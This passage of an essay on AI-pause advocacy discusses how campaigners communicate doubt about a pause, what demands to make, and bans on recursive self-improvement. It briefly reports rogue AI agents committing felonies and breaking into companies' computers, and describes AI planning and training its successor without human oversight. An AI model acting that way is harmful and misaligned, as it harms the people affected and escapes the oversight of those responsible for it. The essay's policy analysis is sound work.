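Consensus uncertainty, or disagreement among experts, caused most of the harm to credibility and belief and never had a positive effect in these experiments. Technical uncertainty had only positive effects or none. Deficient uncertainty had mixed effects, and there were too few studies of scientific uncertainty to say much about it. The contrast looks smaller in the later analysis by Guo and colleagues, where neither disagreement nor technical uncertainty significantly reduced credibility.

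Doubt about a pause is mainly deficient uncertainty, because there is no record of earlier pauses to learn from, and consensus uncertainty, because informed people disagree about what would happen. Miles's 20% comes from his judgement, although it looks like technical uncertainty. The range for unemployment, by contrast, came from a survey with a known margin of error. An advocate can still give the 20% figure, as long as she calls it a judgement and explains the main reason for it. She shouldn't conceal the disagreement among experts, even though admitting it damages trust more than admitting other kinds of doubt, because opponents will mention it anyway and choose which experts to cite.

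It probably helps to raise a doubt before an opponent does, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people trusted scientists more when news stories attributed more of the doubts about a study to the scientists who had done it.

Admitting doubt may also protect trust if things go wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which Batteux and colleagues told people about a COVID-19 vaccine, then later told them it worked less well than they had first heard. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with 800 people, in which an invented health authority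 had announced that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. If legislators adopt a pause and it goes badly, an advocate who promised success will probably lose more trust than one who warned of the risk.

The audience's existing beliefs may matter too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to trust a source less for admitting uncertainty about evidence that supported what they already believed. If so, an advocate who admits doubts could lose more trust at a PauseAI rally than with an audience of sceptics. But van der Bles and colleagues found that people with favourable and unfavourable attitudes to migration reacted to uncertainty on that topic in much the same way.

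### What endorsing a policy costs

For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from a report of a scientific finding to a call for a particular policy. Participants found Wilson about equally credible after five of the six posts, including one calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the posts changed people's trust in climate scientists in general.

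The choice of policy therefore seems to matter more than whether a scientist endorses one. *The Impact of Communicating Advocacy and Scientific Uncertainty on a Scientist's Trustworthiness* (Janssen and Jucks, 2023) cites a follow-up study suggesting that endorsing a popular policy might even make a scientist more credible. Most Americans supported a pause in the 2023 polls, so a researcher who endorsed one would probably lose little credibility with most of the public. But nobody in the experiment was attacking Wilson, whereas an AI researcher who became prominent in a campaign would face well-funded opponents. The experiment can't show how much trust the researcher would keep after those opponents ran advertisements.

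Endorsing a politician is riskier. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and showing the others a message about the journal's new design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and their requests for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

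Newer work also suggests that people object more to partisanship than to policy advice. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed made-up Twitter profiles of academics to 1,700 Americans. The politically neutral academics seemed the most credible, and the others seemed less credible the more strongly they expressed their politics, especially to people on the other side. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Only 23% thought that scientists should not advocate for specific policies, and 52% wanted them more involved in making policy. But people who like the idea of scientists giving policy advice may still object to advice they dislike.

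An AI researcher who says she wants a verified international pause is in much the same position as Wilson. If she campaigns for the congressional bill alongside Sanders and Casar, her situation is closer to *Nature*'s, because many Republicans will take her campaigning as support for the other side. She could reduce that risk by endorsing the parts of the bill she agrees with and appearing with politicians from both parties.

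To test doubt and advocacy together, Janssen and Jucks had 503 people read an interview with a scientist about whether further COVID-19 vaccinations would be useful. The versions varied in whether the scientist mentioned limits to the evidence and whether he said he wanted to advocate a policy instead of only informing people. Readers found him more trustworthy when he mentioned the limits, whether or not he advocated a policy. This is the closest experiment to Miles's situation because the doubt was partly about a remedy. But gaps in the evidence about another vaccine dose are much less alarming than a one in five chance of making a catastrophe more likely.

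An academic with no stake in AI is most like the scientists in these experiments. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic has a financial interest in whether development continues, so listeners may suspect that she is raising doubts about a pause to protect her employer. She should disclose that interest when she states her doubts. PauseAI has no reputation for neutrality to lose by demanding a pause, but people may expect it to exaggerate. If it volunteered a serious doubt, it might gain more trust than a scientist would, because campaigners rarely argue against themselves. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested a campaign group admitting that its demand could backfire.

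### Adding a doubt or adding a detail

A sign reading "PauseAI: but not sure" would express doubt most directly, but Elmore and colleagues rejected it. One of them called generic uncertainty "a waste of words" in a slogan that could carry a concrete detail instead. Another liked "Pause God-like AI" but worried that some people think an AI could never be like a god, and warned that extra qualifiers can confuse people who already have basically the right idea. Somebody replied that the real issue might be whether people do have the right idea.

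"But not sure" is a bad qualifier because it leaves out what the protester is unsure of. Many passers-by would probably conclude that he isn't sure AI is dangerous, although Miles's doubt was about the pause. The phrase also resembles the vague sentence that reduced trust the most in the van der Bles experiments, and people can't judge from it how serious the doubt is.

The extra word in "Pause Frontier AI" removes a reason for doubt rather than admitting the doubt. The reason is that a pause might stop harmless medical software along with dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of Miles's 20 percentage points of doubt come from that worry, 12 from the fear that a rival would carry on, and 3 from everything else. Adding "frontier" would reduce his doubt to 15%. If adding "by treaty" then cut the risk from rivals to 3 points, the doubt he had to admit would fall to 6%. This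 works only if legislators take notice of the extra words, so he would also have to say that he opposes a pause without a treaty.

"God-like" is more vivid than "frontier" but works less well in a demand, because a company could truthfully say that none of its models is God-like and carry on training. Many passers-by won't know what "frontier AI" means, but they can ask, and the term covers work under way now.

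### What PauseAI tells its volunteers

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to "emphasize uncertainty", but it means uncertainty about the danger. It advises them not to say that AI will take over or that human-level AI will arrive in a certain number of years, because nobody can predict the future. It suggests saying that there is a significant chance of AI going wrong soon, and that this is enough reason to act.

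The guidance expresses much more confidence about the remedy. It tells volunteers to point out that countries have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons, and that the concentrated supply chain for AI chips makes enforcement "very feasible". These arguments support the claim that a pause could happen, but don't address whether it might backfire. On competition with China, the guidance tells volunteers to say that the contest is between humanity and AI, which doesn't explain to a worried listener what would happen if China kept developing AI.

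PauseAI also asks its volunteers not to treat uncertainty as a reason for inaction, and recommends the precautionary principle. A volunteer who followed this advice would be well prepared for "How do you know AI is dangerous?" but badly prepared for "What if your pause makes it worse?", because the precaution might itself cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

The same document rejects "tactical self-censorship", in which groups hide how worried they are or which policies they think necessary. It would be consistent for PauseAI to also apply that rule to doubts about a pause. It could ask volunteers to name the most likely way a pause could fail and explain why they want one anyway.

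### One demand at three lengths

Suppose a campaign wants a two-year international pause and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would backfire. The campaign and its numbers are invented. Its sign has five words, about as many as a large audience can be expected to retain:

> Pause frontier AI by treaty

Its speakers and leaflets use a statement of about fifty words:

> The United States, China and other leading AI countries should sign a treaty pausing the training of more powerful AI for two years, with inspections. Existing AI would stay available. We think this would probably make everyone safer, but we give it about a 10% chance of backfiring, mainly through secret training.

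Its policy page explains the proposal in full and lists the campaign's doubts:

- A country might train models secretly and overtake those that kept the treaty. This accounts for about 6 of the 10 percentage points.
- Chips and methods might build up during the pause, so that AI jumps forward when it ends. The treaty would limit the size of the first training runs afterwards, but companies might find ways around the limit.
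- Legislators might use the campaign's popularity to pass a national pause with no treaty. The campaign would oppose this.
- The pause would delay some benefits, possibly including medical treatments, and people could die as a result.
- Governments might keep renewing the pause after the reasons for it had gone.
- Researchers might learn too little in two years to justify the cost.
- Some well-informed people reject any pause. The page names the strongest critics and links to their arguments.
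- The 10% is the organisers' judgement. They would consider anything from 5% to 20% reasonable.

The sign can leave out the length of the pause, the inspections and the 10%, because passers-by don't expect them there. But it must not contradict the longer versions. "Pause AI now" would contradict them because the campaign opposes a national pause and doesn't want to stop all AI. "A pause will save us" would too, because the statement says only that a pause would probably help.

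The statement can leave out the smaller doubts and the reasoning behind the estimate. It has to include the chance of backfiring, because people may decide whether to support the campaign without reading further. It also has to mention the treaty and inspections, since the campaign's estimate depends on them. If the organisers privately thought a treaty without inspections had a 40% chance of backfiring, a speaker who left out inspections would be quoting the 10% estimate for the wrong policy.

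The policy page can leave out only doubts too minor to affect anyone's decision. Nothing on the page should make someone who has read the statement feel tricked. If the page put the chance of the policy backfiring at 30%, the organisers would have to change the statement, even though the figure was already online.

### How stated doubt goes wrong

*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* notes that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent. An advocate may suspect this has happened if people praise her frankness and then ask why the campaign doesn't work out what it wants before bothering them. She can reduce the problem by stating the demand first and then giving her doubt as a number with a reason, as the campaign's statement does.

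Opponents may quote only the qualifier from the invented statement, "about a 10% chance of it backfiring", and reporters who have never seen the whole statement will then ask about the 10%. The organisers can make the qualifier harder to quote alone by putting the comparison in the same sentence: "Even with a 10% chance of backfiring, a treaty is much safer than a race." They can't prevent misquotation altogether, because any doubt they state can be quoted out of context.

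People may also miss the doubt completely. In one of the van der Bles experiments, adding the word "estimated" didn't make figures seem any less certain. The word "probably" might have equally little effect in a speech. The advocate can check by asking a few listeners how likely she thinks it is that a pause would help. If she meant 80% and they answer "completely certain", she needs to give the number. She should also ask what they think she is unsure about, because they may think it is whether AI is dangerous rather than whether a pause would help.

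Finally, few people may read the policy page. The organisers can compare the number of visitors with the size of the crowd, or ask people at a march to name one way the treaty could fail. If most can't, the page still helps the journalists and legislative staff who look for it, but it hasn't informed the campaign's own supporters, so speakers should state the main doubt in their speeches.

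## Choosing how specific the demand should be and when to change it

An advocate can ask for anything from "Careful Now" to a law with prison sentences. The table compares six levels of specificity.

| Level | Example | Gains | Risks | Commits the advocate to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | "AI could kill us all" | Almost anyone who is worried can agree | Companies can agree too, and carry on | Believing the danger is serious |
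| Shifting the burden of proof | "No superintelligence until it's proven safe" | Popular, and needs no estimate of how long safety will take | Legislators may accept a weak proof | Accepting the technology if the proof is good |
| Direction | "Pause AI" | Short and easy to repeat | The authority chooses the version | Wanting most of the likely versions |
| Trigger | "Pause once AI does most AI research" | Costs little until then | It may go off too late, or people may dispute that it has | Supporting the pause when the trigger is met |
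| Building the means to slow down | "Train inspectors now" | Useful for a pause at any date | Governments may never use the means, or may misuse them | Thinking a slowdown might be needed |
| Full mechanism | A bill or draft treaty | Everyone can check the details | Each detail can lose supporters | Defending or disowning every clause |

A campaign can combine levels, for instance by asking governments to train inspectors now and to pause once AI does most AI research. For someone like Miles, the levels differ mainly in how much his doubt matters. He can give a warning whatever he thinks of a pause. He can ask for inspectors as long as he thinks a slowdown might one day be worthwhile, even if he gives an immediate pause a 50% chance of backfiring. To endorse a bill, he has to think it would do more good than harm.

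### What real demands have asked for

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 was purely a warning. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", but they proposed no remedy and so had no doubts to admit about whether one would work. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign it and keep building more powerful models. Some critics thought the statement drew attention away from present harms. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree to any limits.

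The open letter of March 2023 was more specific than "Pause AI". Its signatories wanted a six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, and a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. They said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They addressed the worry about rivals by asking for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", but they didn't mention that a pause might backfire. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry objected that it focused on imagined future systems instead of the people AI was already harming. No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

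In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This shifts the burden of proof to developers. It also allows for some doubt about the remedy, because the prohibition would end if it proved unnecessary. But the signatories didn't specify who would impose the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Dean Ball, who had recently left an AI policy job at the White House, objected that such vague statements feel nice to sign but can't become policy. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

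In July 2026, about 1,337 AI company employees, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's count, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for the means to slow down. Sanders's remark about hitting the brakes applies here, because a company can endorse the letter while it speeds up.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies accept outside evaluators who work inside them, that the industry agree on common safety standards, and that countries, including China, cooperate. He responds to doubt about a pause by asking for a slower pace instead. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, welcomed the call but thought the proposals were short on detail and might be self-serving. She asked who would choose the evaluators and whether antitrust law would let competitors coordinate. She would trust a slowdown more if a government called for it.

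China rejected Amodei's call, according to the links in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The other two steps made more progress. Under a White House accord at the end of September, the companies were allowed to agree on safety standards and asked to accept embedded evaluators, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*. By 19 November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Evaluators were the easiest part of the plan to carry out, because a company can let them in without waiting for its rivals or for China. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't fully answer Ramos's question about antitrust law.

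The Sanders–Casar bill sets out a full mechanism. People who break its rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements, but the pause wouldn't depend on them. The sponsors therefore accept the risk that worries Miles most, that rivals won't pause.

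The sponsors have already had to narrow their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Systems already on sale arguably fit that description. The bill they introduced on 23 September covered only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Anyone who endorsed the ban in the first week of September therefore endorsed a considerably broader ban than the one in the bill.

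The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can change the text then.

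Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, unveiled a bill in September that would ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". This definition depends on what a system could do to a government rather than how it compares with people, so it might cover a swarm of hacking agents that was poor at most human jobs but not a brilliant scientific assistant. Courts would have to decide what "could" means. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and a British ban wouldn't bind laboratories in California.

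### The dispute over banning recursive self-improvement

In 2023 Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, argued against calling for a pause. He thought requiring AI to be safe, explainable and of good quality would work better, according to a summary of 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023). On 20 September 2026 he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied two days later in a blog post titled "Banning self-recursive improvement in AI models?" On 1 October Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who had spent a year at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked in a post what recursive self-improvement is and what banning it would mean. Shapira (2026) later interviewed her and titled two consecutive parts of the interview "Prevent Recursive Self-Improvement, Don't Ban It" and "Build the Speed Dial, Not the Pause Button".

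Klein's demand is narrower than a pause, because companies could still improve AI in other ways. It is also easy to explain, and Fresh Frier (2026), in *Fresh Frier's Shortform*, expects a ban on recursive self-improvement to become the Democrats' main demand on AI safety because it is the most "legible" one. A reader, davelaing, asked how a law would define recursive self-improvement. A law could forbid companies from assigning AI agents to build better models. But engineers at these companies already use AI for ordinary programming and research, and the models do more of this work as they improve, so self-improvement could speed up without anyone deciding to start it.

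The word "self" is also ambiguous. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an AI that modifies itself from one that builds a successor. A law that covered only self-modification would miss what the companies are doing. Casar wants to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", but a rule about capacity would also cover a model that could do AI research even if nobody used it for that.

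In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes for himself, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input for making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron or software engineers use software to write software. In strong recursion, the technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI as an input to that development.

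The table applies three possible bans to four practices.

| Practice | Ban on any AI help | Ban on AI-led research | Ban on AI development without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer has AI fix a bug in training code | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI agents run experiments that people designed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI agents choose the experiments, and people approve each new model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
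| AI plans and trains its successor with no real oversight | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All three could appear on a sign as "Ban recursive self-improvement" but would have very different effects. In a November study of Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Ball suspects that people still specify most of those tasks. If so, the narrowest ban would not affect this acceleration. The broadest would stop it, but would also forbid much of what Anthropic's engineers do every day, since the company says that Claude had written 80% of its merged code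 by May.

A ban on any AI help would also stop some safety work. Ball points out that companies use AI to monitor other AI agents, improve their own cybersecurity and study alignment, and he thinks safety might be impossible without that help. He accepts that weak recursion could make AI much more dangerous within about a year, and responds by calling for embedded evaluators, audits and mandatory incident reports. His employer would benefit if legislators agreed with him, but his point about safety work is still a good one.

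Ball's comparison with iron is less convincing. AI can take over a little more of a researcher's planning each month, which iron never did for a smith. A company could therefore pass from weak to strong recursion without crossing a clear line. Ball sees almost no evidence of strong recursion so far, but by the time the evidence was clear, it might be too late to do much about it.

A government could slow self-improvement without banning an activity so hard to define. It could require companies to wait before using a new model to develop the next one, as Amodei proposed. Suppose a hypothetical company produces a new model every four months and immediately uses it to develop the next. A three-month wait would lengthen the cycle to as much as seven months, so the company would produce three or four new models in two years instead of six. It could keep using its older models during the wait,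 so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Evaluators could check compliance from records of who had access to the new model, without judging whether an engineer's work counted as self-improvement.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested another rule, which Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everybody else would have access to it. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, said that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a rival could use the best model to build a better one, so the frontier could advance under a new leader. Howard's rule is specific enough for readers to find this mistake, whereas nobody can check "Ban recursive self-improvement" for a similar one until somebody writes the law.

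Self-improvement could also serve as a trigger. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By early November the company was warning investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*).

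The METR study shows how much the wording of a trigger matters. A demand to slow down once a company improves its models twice as fast as before would arguably have taken effect in November, but a demand to slow down once AI *by itself* doubles the rate would not have, because METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. An advocate who demands a trigger should therefore also demand that someone outside the company determine whether it has been met, and publish enough for others to check.

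An advocate who mainly fears losing control of AI could accept Ball's narrow law, but one who fears that AI will improve faster than society can adapt needs something like the waiting period. Both might support Klein's demand, and a legislature could then pass the narrow law and tell both that it had done what they asked. Fresh Frier similarly worries that industry lobbyists will weaken a ban until it prevents no self-improvement.

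### When others fill in the details

A vague demand can bring together people who would never agree on a bill. Bannon and Hinton, for example, have little else in common. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, an editor at The American Conservative admits with some embarrassment that he agrees with Klein, whom he usually attacks, about the danger. A politician is more likely to listen to the editor and Klein together than to either alone. A vague demand is appealing mainly because neither man would have to give up his other opinions.

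The drawback is that somebody else may decide what the coalition wants. In 2026 Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their moratorium on building data centres, which the 2023 letter never mentioned. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, still cites the letter in support. It also cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who had said they would support slowing down or pausing if other countries did too. The announcement quotes these conditions accurately, but the moratorium doesn't meet them.

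The journalist Stephen Witt similarly cited the wide support for the letter "Pacing the Frontier" among people in the industry when he called for a global pause on AI research. Many signatories may well agree with him, but the letter doesn't show that they do, because they could sign it without wanting a pause.

An advocate who demands only a direction may also have to decide whether to welcome a bad policy that moves that way. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira said the government had acted "like a clown show", from bad motives and without considering China or a treaty. He was still happy, because the ban proved that a government could stop an AI model. Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts interviewing him, replied that such unstructured action looks selective and almost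 vengeful, and leads people in the industry to mistrust the government. Shapira is right that the precedent makes later action easier to imagine. But it is a precedent for arbitrary bans as well as careful ones, and mistrust would make the companies less willing to show inspectors their work.

Support can also arrive before the advocates have a plan. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, possible presidential candidates rushed out proposals on AI within weeks. Politicians in a hurry will take a text from whoever has one ready. In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to but weaker than another bill, the FRONTIER Act. If campaigners have spent three years winning support for "Pause AI" and the only finished draft belongs to an AI company, the company may benefit more from that support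 than the campaigners do.

### Dividing the work and signing joint texts

Different people can write the slogan and the law. In his 2023 interview, Klein said policymaking depends on personal relationships with the few people in Washington who write legislation, and thought the AI safety community had neglected them. Some groups now specialise in policy work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to develop ways to oversee models that can improve themselves. According to a summary of Import AI, the Institute for Law & AI recommends that governments build up auditing capacity and introduce transparency rules and whistleblower protections now, without heavy regulation, so that they can choose later.

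This division suits someone like Miles, who can explain the danger well but doesn't trust himself to design a treaty. But campaigners ask the public to support the result, so they can't leave everything to the drafters. They should agree with the drafters beforehand on a few terms that a law must contain, such as inspections and a treaty, and publish them. They can then oppose a bill that lacks those terms without seeming to change their minds. The drafters should warn campaigners when a popular phrase has no workable legal meaning, as davelaing's question suggests may be true of "recursive self-improvement".

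An organiser will eventually ask an advocate to sign a text that she only partly accepts. If the text is a bill with several parts, favouring the whole bill isn't reason enough to sign, because a legislature may pass only some of the parts. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that she values a ban on superintelligence at +10, a national pause at −4 and a new federal department at +3, so the whole bill is worth +9 to her. If her signature raises the chance of the ban by 0.1 percentage points, of the pause by 0.5 and of the department by 0.2, the expected contributions are +0.01, −0.02 and +0.006, or −0.004 in total. Signing would then do slight harm, even though she would be glad to see the whole bill pass.

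An advocate who has doubts about part of a bill can reduce the problem by endorsing only the part she supports. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, signed on in support of the Sanders–Casar bill, but in his statement he specifically praised a ban on superintelligence, which he called positive "for the foreseeable future". He added that he wasn't speaking for his employer. Few people read such statements, and organisers usually report only the number of names, so an advocate with a serious objection should also publish it under her own name. She shouldn't sign if she objects to the part most likely to pass.

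Small disagreements are a poor reason to refuse to sign, since no statement would get a thousand signatures if everyone refused over them. An advocate should accept wording she merely dislikes, but not a factual claim she thinks is false. Raising objections early also helps. Before publication, organisers who want a famous name may change a sentence to get it, but once a thousand people have signed, the organisers can't change it without asking everyone again.

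### Deciding in advance what would change the demand

People rarely notice by themselves that their demand has stopped making sense. They can make it easier by writing down beforehand what they would count as evidence against it. The invented campaign for a two-year treaty might publish this list:

| If the organisers learn that | They will |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can't reliably find secret training | Stop demanding the treaty until they can |
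| A national pause without a treaty is close to passing | Oppose it publicly |
| Companies can make AI much more dangerous without larger training runs | Ask for limits on AI research as well |
| Researchers have learned little after 18 months of the pause | Oppose renewing it |

Numbers make such promises harder to evade. The organisers gave their treaty a 10% chance of backfiring. Suppose they also think the harm if it backfired would be four times the benefit if it worked. By the break-even rule, they should drop the demand if the chance of backfiring rises above 20%. Inspectors then hold a trial and miss several hidden training runs. The organisers judge this result three times as likely if the treaty would backfire as if it would work. The odds of backfiring therefore rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. This is above 20%, so the organisers should stop demanding that treaty and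 ask for better inspections. Because the factor of three is their own judgement, they should write it down before they see the trial's result.

The campaign's organisers shouldn't make this decision alone. Their jobs and friendships may depend on the demand, and the experiments with debaters suggest that arguing for it will have made them overconfident. They could ask a small panel, including at least one well-informed critic, to review the demand every six months and publish its conclusion. The organisers could reject the panel's advice, but they would have to explain why. A fixed schedule also protects the campaign from changing its demand after every alarming headline. Between reviews, the demand should change only in response to something on the published list.

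Fresh Frier does some of this informally. He gives a 70% chance that governments will act in time over the next three years to avoid most short-term risks, and names two developments he thinks would spread alarm much faster. One is news that Anthropic has fully automated more than 5% of its AI research, and the other is a METR update showing even faster AI-driven progress. He says he is writing partly to test his judgement. Because his predictions are written down, anyone can check them later, and he can't easily claim to have expected something else.

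An advocate who changes a demand should say so as publicly as she made it. The Sanders–Casar announcement of 23 September gave the narrower definition of superintelligence without mentioning the earlier one, so a supporter who had read only the first summary would have kept defending the earlier, broader ban. Erik Hoel was more open about changing his mind in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026). He recalls that his early essays about AI drew some people into the pause movement, that using the models after GPT-4 made him more sceptical, and that he got several important things wrong. He lists what changed his mind in 2026, including AI's solutions to major problems in mathematics and at least 20 felonies by rogue AI agents, and now wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies.

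A campaign that changes its demand should tell the legislators who took a political risk for the old one before they read about the change in a newspaper. It should also tell volunteers what to do with the old signs. The announcement should explain whether the campaign thinks it was wrong from the start or the facts have changed, because critics will assume the first. For example, it could say, "We asked for a two-year treaty because we thought inspectors could find secret training. A trial has shown that they can't yet, so we are asking governments to fix that first." This may disappoint some supporters, but it gives them a better reason to believe the campaign next time.

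### Was calling for a pause in 2023 a mistake?

Shapira asked Hastings-Woodhouse this question in their interview, and advocates still disagree about it. Those who call it a mistake can cite Amodei's view that researchers had too little to learn from the models of that time. Models more powerful than GPT-4 came out without a catastrophe, so the letter may have made later warnings easier to dismiss. The companies also learned that they could ignore such a demand with few consequences. On this view, advocates should have waited to call for a pause until 2026, when AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers.

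On the other side, the letter arguably did a great deal of good even though nobody complied with it. It prompted the polls that convinced Elmore the public was on her side. Max Tegmark, who helped to organise it, told the *Guardian* that September that he considered it a success because politicians had begun to take the danger seriously. The warnings also had to start before the danger was obvious to give governments time to prepare. Advocates in March 2023 couldn't know how quickly the next models would improve, so it is unfair to fault the letter because those models turned out not to be catastrophic.

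These answers are partly about the pause as a policy and partly about the letter as a campaign. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have had little effect, good or bad. The letter probably did more good than harm, since it got a neglected subject discussed and there is little sign that it discredited later warnings. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" and the joint calls from the heads of AI companies came three years later.

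The letter's organisers might still have done better with a different headline. Further down, they asked for new regulators, independent audits and a way to track large concentrations of computing power. Governments that had started on these in 2023 would have some of the tools that the employees were still asking for in July 2026. But hardly anyone remembers these requests, and when Sanders's office quoted the letter three years later, it quoted only the pause and the moratorium. A letter that led with tracking computing power would have asked for something more useful, but far fewer people would probably have read it.
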